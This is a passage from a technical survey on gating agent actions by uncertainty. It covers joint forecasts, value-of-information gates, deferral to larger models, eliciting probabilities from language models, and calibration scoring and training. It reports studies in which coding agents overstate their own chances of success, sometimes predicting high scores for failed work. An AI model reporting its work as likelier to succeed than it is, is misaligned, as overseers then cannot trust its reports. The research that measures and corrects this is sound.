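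As with the two Sams and the unreliable mail service, the predictive distribution for the shutdown doesn't show which kind of risk the agent faces, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to ask.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to show what a forecast for a single toss, called a marginal forecast, leaves out. One coin is known to be fair. The other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The marginal forecast is a 50% chance of heads for both coins, but the joint predictive distribution, which gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes, differs between them.

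| Forecast | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 50% | 50% |
| Two heads in two tosses | 25% | 50% |
| One head and one tail | 50% | 0% |
| Two tails in two tosses | 25% | 50% |

The first toss of the fair coin gives no information about later tosses, whereas the first toss of the other coin shows how every later toss will land. Someone who can choose either coin for each of ten tosses and wants as many heads as possible should start with the coin of unknown bias, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. This plan yields 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 for the fair coin alone, but it can't be worked out from the two 50% forecasts alone.

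For a gate, the colleague's reply corresponds to the first toss and the result of the shutdown to the second. If the risk is that a colleague uses the server, the gate should forecast a 50% chance of "nobody uses it" followed by a harmless shutdown and a 50% chance of "I need it" followed by a harmful one. If the risk is a surge of traffic, either result is equally likely after any reply. The gate can calculate $V_S$ from a joint forecast of the reply and the result, but not from separate forecasts of each.

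### Joint forecasts and the quality of decisions

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) argue that joint forecasts are essential for a broad class of decisions. In one of their examples, a service recommends two films out of four and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user is one of two equally likely types. Two of the films are specialised. Each delights a different type and bores the other, so each has a 50% chance of success. The other two films have broader appeal and a 62% chance each. Choosing the films with the best individual chances leaves a risk of more than 10% that the user enjoys neither. Choosing the two specialised films makes success almost certain, because one of them will suit the user whichever type they are.

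A similar problem arises when an agent learns by trying things. Wen and colleagues describe a set of actions in which all but one succeed at random half the time. The other either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. An agent should try that action first, since one attempt shows whether to keep using it. Marginal forecasts give every action a 50% chance of success, so an agent that relies on them can find the informative one only by luck.

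They also prove a guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a decision based on a joint forecast falls short of the best achievable decision by at most

$$\sqrt{2d}$$

on average, where $d$ is the forecast's expected error, measured by a standard distance between distributions called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An error of 0.005, for example, limits the shortfall to 0.1. The guarantee covers any decision whose reward depends only on the outcomes in the joint forecast. Good marginal forecasts offer no such protection. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, prove that a model can have a small marginal error and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. Their proof shows that such a decision problem exists, which leaves open how often one arises.

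Wang, Sun and Grosse doubted in a 2021 paper that the difference matters in practice. They argued that scores for joint forecasts depend almost entirely on the quality of the marginal forecasts. Wen and colleagues dispute the paper.

The Neural Testbed provides evidence on this disagreement by generating random problems in which a model learns to sort points into two classes, then scoring its forecasts for one point at a time and for ten points together. Osband and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary neural network with six methods for representing uncertainty. The methods were nearly indistinguishable on single points, with accuracies between 79.0% and 79.6%. On ten points together, the ordinary network had an error of 1.367. A popular method, training several networks and pooling their forecasts, barely reduced the error, to 1.356, but giving each of those networks a different random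 starting assumption reduced it to 1.015.

The researchers then had all but the most computationally expensive method choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions, learning from the results over 50,000 steps. Methods with better joint forecasts lost less reward, while the quality of marginal forecasts did not correlate significantly with the losses. This is good evidence against relying on marginal scores to pick a method for an agent that learns as it goes. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has one chance to ask about one email, because early discoveries in the experiment improved thousands of later choices. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

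### Reducible uncertainty in a conversation

Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible is useful for agents at all. One reason is that the labels shift once an agent can ask a question, as with the Harry Potter film. Another is that the definitions conflict. In one of their examples, which is much like the coin of unknown bias, a learner has concluded that the probability of an event is either 0 or 1. Researchers who measure reducible uncertainty by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree would call it as high as possible here, while those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain would call it almost zero.

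Estimates of the two kinds are also hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. A gate that used both estimates would therefore have little more information than a gate that used one.

They propose that researchers begin with the interaction instead. An agent should first work out what the user has left unspecified, such as the country or even the nature of the task. It should then choose follow-up questions that narrow down the answer, allowing for what the user is likely to know and how many questions they will tolerate. Finally, it should describe any remaining uncertainty in words, including which possibilities are still open, why it can't decide between them and what would settle it. Models at the time were poor at the first step. In a 2024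 test that the paper cites, the best model recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of this is compatible with the value-of-information calculation. A gate can calculate $V_S$ without classifying the uncertainty, because $V_S$ concerns one question and one decision. For the coin that always lands the same way, both definitions are compatible with the same joint forecast, under which one toss would reveal how it lands. The criticism applies more directly to a gate that asks a question whenever a general measure of reducible uncertainty is high, because such a measure does not identify which response would help. For example, Lin and colleagues match a missing fact with a search or deferral, whereas an early mistake that has spread through later steps may require the agent to go back and plan again.

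Conversation makes the calculation harder because the missing context could be almost anything, so the agent has to think of good questions before it can forecast the replies. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that calibrated numbers are preferable when the recipient is another automated system, since a threshold on a number is simpler to apply than a rule for interpreting prose. A gate is such a system, but the person it refers a doubtful action to may gain more from a written account of the doubt, which could help them catch a larger share of bad actions.

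### Gates that pay for help

The simplest gate of this kind gets help whenever the agent seems unsure, without predicting what the help would change. *ReDAct*, the system in which a small model defers to a larger one, tests this approach. Its gate measures how improbable the small model's wording of a proposed action is under that model's own probabilities. If the score exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice tasks so that the large model would be called about five times per task.

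The table gives results for the small model Qwen3-80B paired with GPT-5.2. The tests covered 400 household tasks in ALFWorld and 200 MiniGrid tasks in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Small model, deferring at random | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
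| Small model, deferring when uncertain | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the uncertainty gate matched GPT-5.2 at 36% of the cost, using it to choose only about 15% of the actions. In MiniGrid, the gate fell four percentage points short. Deferring at random produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement in ALFWorld, so most of the benefit came from using the better model some of the time, and the rest came from choosing when to use it. The uncertainty score was only moderately good at identifying bad steps. When GPT-5.2 judged one step good and another bad, the bad one had the higher score 68% of the time.

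In ALFWorld, the calls also came mostly late in the task, after the small model had gone wrong. A high score shows that the agent is in trouble, but a gate that predicted the benefit of help might have called the large model sooner. The simple threshold still works reasonably well here because the large model usually makes better decisions and the calls cost similar amounts.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a gate that forecasts the benefit of asking for advice. A learner explores BabyAI, a set of simple simulated worlds, and can pay a language model for advice. Before each possible call, the gate predicts the replies it might receive and what the learner would do after each one, including when the learner would reject the advice or be unable to read it. The gate averages the predicted results, subtracts the result of not asking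 and a margin for error, and makes the call only if the remainder exceeds the price.

In a task where the learner had to go to an object, its average reward was 0.093 without advice. Asking at every step cut the reward to 0.056, because the advice was often bad and overrode a learner that was improving by itself. A gate based only on uncertainty made 557 calls over 60 rounds and scored 0.087. The value-of-advice gate made 75 calls and scored 0.122. In a second task, the value-of-advice gate made about 60 calls with no measurable benefit, so it did not detect that the advice was useless there.

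The researchers also tested the gate's timing by comparing it with two others that made the same number of calls, one at random moments and one near the start of training. Across two tasks and two advisers, the gate clearly beat random timing in only one of four cases and never clearly beat the early schedule. It used over 97% fewer calls than asking every time, but a developer who knew the right number of calls could have done about as well with a fixed schedule. The gate did ask less as the price of advice rose. In the first task, it made 4.16 calls per round when advice was free, 0.56 at a price of 0.01 and none at 0.05.

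Shihab and colleagues also tested whether joint forecasts are needed, using a small artificial problem where they knew how the adviser's replies depended on the true situation. One version of the gate forecast the replies and the situation separately. It never asked for advice and scored 0.457, the same as a learner without an adviser. A version that treated the advice only as a suggested action scored 0.566, and one that also used each reply to update its forecast of the situation scored 0.620.

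In another artificial problem, the researchers could calculate the exact value of each call and use it to calibrate the gate. With the gate, the learner asked 0.12 times per round, compared with 7.8 for a learner that always asked, and closed 47% of the gap between having no advice and having perfect advice. The gate's forecasts were less reliable with real language models as advisers. The margin for error was meant to cover the forecast's mistakes 90% of the time, but it did so in only 47% of the cases where the gate predicted that a call would help. Calibrating those cases separately raised the figure to 85% but did not measurably increase reward.

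## Obtaining a forecast from a language-model agent

The calculations so far assumed that a forecast was already available. Developers have six main ways to get one from a language model. Some need almost no extra computation, while others need several model calls or a record of past outcomes. Most produce a single score, and only some can produce a distribution over the consequences of an action.

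### Sources of a forecast

| Source | Access needed | Extra model calls per action | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the generated text | The model's own probabilities | None | A score |
| Stated probability | Text only | None or one | A score, or a distribution if the prompt lists outcomes |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several | A distribution over what the model would do |
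| Disagreement among models | Several models | One per model | A pooled forecast and a measure of disagreement |
| Predictor reading the internal state | The model's internals and labelled past outcomes | None | Usually a score |
| Separate forecasting model | Labelled past outcomes | One, often to a small model | A score or a distribution |

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A gate can average these probabilities over the text of a proposed action. ReDAct used a score of this kind to decide when to call its larger model. But a model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so the answer looks nearly certain by the time the model writes it down. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested these probabilities on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The probabilities were misleading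 as chances of being right, with a calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) of 0.36. They still ranked answers better than any other method compared, scoring right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time.

A developer can also ask the model for a probability. This works with any model, and the question can name the event that matters, such as whether an email will reach the right Sam. The usual problem is overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all three gave estimates above the actual success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify rather than criticise it.

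Another option is to run the model several times and count how often the results match. The count should ignore differences in wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. It makes sense to group actions by effect, so that two database commands that delete the same rows belong together even if they are worded differently, while a command that deletes one extra row belongs in another group.

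The group sizes give a distribution over the agent's actions, not their consequences, so ten drafts can all be addressed to Sam in finance when the user meant the other Sam. Training can also make a model repeat itself. Puri, Damani and colleagues (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026) drew 30 diagnoses per patient from a model trained to give one best answer, and got about four different diagnoses on average. A version trained to list alternatives gave about eight, and more of them were correct. Agreement among samples may therefore reflect the model's training more than the evidence.

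Several models can disagree in ways that one model's forecast would hide. If $p_1,\dots,p_M$ are their forecasts, $\bar p$ is the average forecast and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a forecast is, then

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose two models each give a 50% chance of a leak. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and their disagreement is 0 bits. If one model instead gives 0% and the other 100%, the average and its entropy are the same, but the disagreement is 1 bit. In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) calculates this disagreement from repeated passes through one small model with random components, and uses it as one signal for deciding whether the model answers, deliberates further, looks something up or abstains.

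Different models can also make the same mistake. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models forecast whether coding tasks would succeed. Before any work began, all three predicted the same result for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A developer with access to a model's internal representations can train a small predictor, often called a probe, on them. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) takes the representations from the points where an agent chooses actions, compresses them into 64 numbers per task and fits a simple statistical model to predict success. A probe needs almost no compute to run, but it may learn patterns specific to its training tasks. The probe that Damani and colleagues trained had a calibration error of 0.10 on questions similar to its training questions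 and 0.38 on other kinds.

Most probes give a score, but *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains them to predict the whole spread of numbers that a model would produce if sampled many times. With Llama-2-7B, intervals meant to cover 50%, 90% and 95% covered roughly 52%, 91% and 96%. This avoids repeated sampling, but if the model's own answers are overconfident, the probe's predictions will be too.

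The remaining option is a separate model that reads the proposed action and forecasts its result. Damani and colleagues trained a full-sized second model to judge the first one's answers. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. Both errors were lower than the probe's, but the second model requires much more compute. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a small model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. Such a model could forecast a gate's outcome classes directly, but only if it had enough recorded or simulated examples of each class to learn from.

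### Agents that forecast their own success

Kaddour and colleagues tested agents' stated probabilities of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read files but not run the tests.

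Before the attempt, the forecasting agent saw the task description and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the work done after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed change. In another version of this review, the agent was instructed to look for bugs before giving its forecast. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a successful attempt received a higher forecast than a failed one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

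| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after it | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Calibration error before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
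| Ranking before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ranking after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Ranking after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every model was far too confident. Across all the methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. A gate that passed changes with forecasts of 70% or higher would have let through most of the failures.

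All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the finished work. The differences are small enough to be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it did not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy implementation, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82%, but the change failed.

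The bug-hunting prompt produced the best-calibrated forecasts of those made before or after the work. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the change 25%. The change failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

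The prompt could have improved calibration by making the agent more pessimistic about everything. This happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose forecasts fell by about 11 points for good changes and 12 for bad ones. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts with a simple statistical correction worked much better, cutting the calibration error to 0.01, but like any such rescaling it left the ranking as poor as before. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered forecasts more for bad changes than for good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This suggests that the search found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant.

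The forecasts made during the work show the same gap between calibration and usefulness. Confidence fell over time in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Three-quarters of the way through the tasks, GPT's calibration error was 0.19, lower than with the bug-hunting prompt, but its ranking score was only 0.53.

With only 100 tasks, and 22 successes for Gemini, these comparisons between methods are imprecise, but the overconfidence is clear. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence in every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested on 1,140 short programming tasks, although most of the models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

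Barkan and colleagues also tested how models act on their forecasts. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a failed one. A model could complete about half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and began to make money. It did so mostly by becoming more cautious, since it got no better at telling which contracts it was more likely to complete. All the models chose roughly as expected utility recommends given their own estimates, but they made poor decisions because those estimates were too high.

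Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked on longer tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues did not see this in Claude Opus 4.5. This difference may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate observer. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

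Newer models still misjudge their own work, but not always in the same direction. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their scores on ProgramBench, where hidden tests determine the real score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, sometimes predicting scores in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points. On one large project, however, the last two models each predicted about 70%, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

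A correction that subtracts 20 points would therefore improve Opus 4.8's forecasts but worsen Opus 5's. Smaller models need larger corrections. On one set of command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) measured a gap of 13 points between predicted and actual success for GLM-5.2, a large model, and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

### Whether disagreement improves rejection

If more information helps a gate, one that uses both the average confidence of several models and their disagreement should reject bad predictions better than one that uses confidence alone. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues set out to test this on medical images in *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026). They trained groups of three or five classifiers on each of twelve datasets. They then trained a small network, on cases held out of the classifiers' training, to predict when the group's diagnosis would be wrong. Its inputs were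 the group's average confidence in its top diagnosis and a number meant to capture disagreement.

The learned gate outperformed a fixed threshold on average confidence, reducing the main measure by 68.2% on average. This measure is the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over every possible level of strictness.

We can learn little about disagreement from this result, because the second input is the entropy of the averaged forecast, $H(\bar p)$ in the formula above. This entropy is the same whether two models both give 50% or one gives 0% and the other 100%. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the top probability determines this entropy, so the second input adds no information.

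A comparison on two of the datasets points the same way. The table shows the same error measure, so lower is better.

| Rejection method | Head scans | COVID-19 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence only | 0.0334 | 0.0058 |
| Confidence and the second number, in a fixed mix | 0.0282 | 0.0081 |
| Learned gate | 0.0089 | 0.0020 |

Mixing in the second number at a fixed ratio helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, while learning the rule from past mistakes helped on both. The gain on head scans rests on few cases, since the published percentages correspond to only 30 test images. With five classifiers, the ordinary threshold rejected five of these images and the learned gate rejected two, and each let two errors through.

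DEGRE is therefore good evidence for training a gate on its own record of failures, at least for medical images. It does not show whether real disagreement between models would improve the gate further.

### Asking for a distribution over outcomes

A developer can list the possible outcomes and ask the agent for a distribution over them. For the clean-up of customer records, the list might be success, a recoverable error, a permanent loss and anything else. The outcomes must not overlap, so a clean-up that causes both a recoverable error and a permanent loss should count only as the worse of the two. Each outcome also needs a test that someone can apply afterwards. "Permanent loss" could mean that at least one record is missing and no copy exists, which is easier to check than "serious damage".

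The "anything else" class matters because models tend to divide all the probability among the listed options. Puri and colleagues saw this in a model they trained to give three possible answers with a probability for each. On hard questions with a single right answer, the three probabilities tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

The model should then give its forecast in a fresh context that includes the proposed action and the state of the database but not the agent's reasons for acting. This avoids asking an agent to criticise a decision it has just defended. The results of the bug-hunting prompt suggest that the model should also look for ways the action could go wrong before it gives any numbers.

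The model should give the probabilities for all the classes in one reply. When Damani and colleagues collected a confidence for each of several answers separately, the totals often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions, even though only one answer could be right. If a reply's total is slightly off 100%, the developer can divide each probability by the total. If it is far off, the model may have misunderstood the classes, and asking again is safer. The developer should check each reply's total before averaging, because replies that total 110% and 90% average to 100%.

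The table shows five replies with invented figures.

| Reply | Success | Recoverable error | Permanent loss | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 97% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 94% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

With the first company's costs, and with "anything else" counted as a recoverable error, the clean-up has an expected value of about -664 under the average. Under the fourth reply alone, the expected value would be +42.5 and the clean-up would go ahead, because that reply gives a permanent loss zero probability.

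Averaging replies to the same question removes some of this noise but not any bias the replies share. Damani and colleagues found that averaging repeated confidence estimates improved them only modestly, because estimates for the same answer were usually similar.

The customer clean-up's break-even chance of one in 2,700 also requires a finer scale than models often use. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent reports its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so the smallest nonzero chance it can express is 1%. A model that answers "1%" whenever an outcome is merely conceivable would block every clean-up of customer records. The prompt can ask for odds such as "one in 5,000", but a query that checks for a backup would be better evidence than any stated number.

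If the harm is a quantity, such as how many records the agent will destroy, the developer can ask for points on the distribution instead of classes. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested several prompts, one of which asks for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

### How often the truth falls inside

OpenEstimate tests the distributions that language models predict for 178 statistics they are unlikely to have memorised. Renda and colleagues created these statistics by applying random filters to large datasets. One example is the average weight of American adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. A model's forecasts were about as informative as five random data points from the group in question.

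The spread of the forecasts was often wrong. For statistics about company funding, even the best models' forecasts were so narrow that only 80% of the true values fell within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.7% for a calibrated bell curve. The models did better on pay and health, where over 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations for the best models, compared with 95% for a calibrated bell curve. Changing the prompt, the format of the forecast or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

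The forecasts were more useful when combined with real data. Renda and colleagues updated the forecasts of OpenAI's o4-mini with five data points, and about 70% of the time the result was closer to the truth than the five points alone. A gate could likewise start from a model's forecast and revise it as the gate's log of outcomes grows.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about news events between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search older articles first. About 90% of the intervals should have contained the true value, but only 79.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's did, 76.4% of Grok 4's and 75.3% of GPT-5.4's. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest rate, at 61.5%.

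The prompt's wording mattered more here than in OpenEstimate. When it asked for an interval without naming a probability, GPT-5.4's share fell to 68.2%. More reasoning helped some models and not others, raising Claude Opus 4.5's share from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at a medium reasoning setting. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also reports that larger models do better but extra reasoning does not reliably help.

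The shortfall grew as the requested probability rose from 80% to 95%, which is a concern for gates that rely on forecasts of rare outcomes. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) requested intervals for numerical estimates with probabilities as high as 99.8%, and every model it tested also fell short.

Some of these errors look easy to correct. *CausalDS* (2026) had data-science agents estimate causal effects and give 95% intervals. Of the intervals that missed the true value, 72% were in roughly the right place but too narrow. Widening the intervals would therefore fix many of the misses, but not those centred on the wrong value.

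All of these tests concern facts about the world, future events or results of data analysis. They do not measure how well a model divides probability among the possible harms of its own next action. Their results are a reason to expect overconfidence in those forecasts too, but we can't tell from them how large it would be.

### Training with calibration rewards

Overconfidence comes partly from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this reward doesn't penalize wrong guesses and gives no incentive to express uncertainty.

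Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right, and it earns

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a proper scoring rule, which means that the model does best on average by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Reporting 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while reporting 100% gives 0.40.

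One might worry that the model would choose answers that are sure to be wrong and report 0%, which avoids any penalty. But if the true probability is $p$ and the model reports it honestly, its average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so accuracy and honesty don't conflict. The choice of scoring rule matters because a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive about -0.19 on average. This is less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and given with 0% confidence.

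The researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with some necessary documents missing. The new reward gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21. That was lower than the error of the probe or the separate judging model, but still too high for a gate to rely on the probabilities as stated.

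The model also learned to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number. To separate the effect of this reasoning from that of the reward, Damani and colleagues removed the reasoning from the trained model, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the reasoning to the ordinary model left its error at 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a prompt alone could not replace it.

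Puri and colleagues extended the method from one answer to several. Their model lists three answers with a probability for each, and its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities. In a medical task where several diagnoses could be acceptable, the calibration error for the top diagnosis was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model rewarded only for listing correct diagnoses. In programming tasks, the equivalent error was 0.37, compared with 0.54, which is still large. In the medical task, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give only one.

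For agents, it is less obvious what the reward should measure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses success on the whole task, because several actions may be reasonable at any one step, but this target does not reflect how bad a failure is.

Training on outcome classes would address this, and some scoring rules account for the order of the classes. The ranked probability score, which *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes as part of the reward for one such model, penalises probability more heavily the further it is from the true class. Suppose two forecasts each give a clean-up a 90% chance of success, and it succeeds. If the first forecast put the remaining 10% on a recoverable error and the second put it on a permanent loss, the second would receive twice the penalty. The score gives each step between classes equal weight, whereas for the first company a permanent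 loss costs 500 times as much as a recoverable error. Training also needs examples of permanent losses, which developers may have to simulate.

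## Measuring and correcting calibration

A developer can score an agent's recorded forecasts against the outcomes of its actions, but different scores can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose an agent carries out 100 actions and 80 succeed. Forecaster A gives every action an 80% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 80 of the actions a 90% chance, and 76 of those succeed. It gives the other 20 a 30% chance, and 4 of those succeed. By the most common measure of calibration, A is perfect and B is not, but a gate would do much better with B because B's forecasts separate the actions that are likely to succeed from those that are likely to fail.

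### Scores for a single probability

A reliability diagram plots stated probabilities on the horizontal axis and observed frequencies on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. Forecaster A has a single point, on the diagonal at 80%. Forecaster B has one point above the diagonal, because actions given 90% succeeded 95% of the time, and one below it, because actions given 30% succeeded 20% of the time. B can tell which actions are risky, but both of its stated probabilities should be further from 50%.

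Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts the forecasts into $M$ groups, called bins, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is the average forecast in that bin, and $\bar y_m$ is the share of the bin's actions that succeeded. A's ECE is 0 and B's is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

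The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. This squared error is the proper scoring rule that Damani and colleagues used as a penalty in training. A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.074. The score splits into three parts, as Lin and colleagues describe. With the forecasts grouped by stated probability $p_k$, and with $\bar y$ for the overall success rate, it equals

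$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, and resolution is the credit for sorting actions into groups with different success rates. Both are zero for A. B has a penalty of 0.004 and a credit of 0.090 for separating the risky actions from the safe ones. The base-rate term depends only on how often actions succeed, so it is 0.16 for both forecasters.

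The log score is the average of $-\ln(q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, and it reacts more strongly than the Brier score to errors about rare events. In the clean-up of customer records, the chance of permanent loss was one in 200. A forecaster who puts it at one in 10,000 would lead the first company to go ahead, at an average loss of 461.5 per clean-up. If a developer scores only the forecasts of permanent loss, this error makes the Brier score about 0.5% worse than the correct forecast's and the log score 47% worse. However, the log score becomes infinite if even one event happens that the forecaster gave zero probability.

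AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score in the table of coding agents, is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success is ranked higher, with ties counted as half. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. B ranks the success higher in 1,216 of them and ties in 368, so its AUROC is (1,216 + 368/2) / 1,600 = 0.875. A ties in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

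| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.500 | 0.277 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.875 |

### What calibration adds to discrimination

Suppose a success gains 50 and a failure loses 200, as in the log clean-up, so the gate should act when the chance of success is above 80%. With A's forecasts, every action is exactly at the threshold. Running all 100 gains 80 × 50 and loses 20 × 200, for a net gain of zero, the same as running none. With B's forecasts, the gate runs the 80 actions marked 90% and drops the rest, for a net gain of 76 × 50 − 4 × 200 = 3,000.

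The difference is discrimination, meaning how well the forecasts separate actions that will succeed from actions that will fail. The ICLR Blogposts article stresses that calibration concerns averages over all the actions that share a forecast. A gate, however, decides about one action at a time. The article traces a common confusion between calibration and discrimination to the opening of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), an influential paper on image classifiers and similar models. That paper justifies calibration with the example of a diagnosis system that hands over to a doctor when its confidence is low, which requires discrimination.

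Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. In an example from the article, a classifier is right on 80% of one half of its images and 20% of the other half. Its confidence is 90% on the first half and 70% on the second, so it ranks the halves correctly but is overconfident about both. A user who wants 80% accuracy and trusts these scores would accept everything, since the average confidence is 80%, but would get only 50% accuracy. A user with labelled images could reach 80% by testing different thresholds on them, without correcting the scores.

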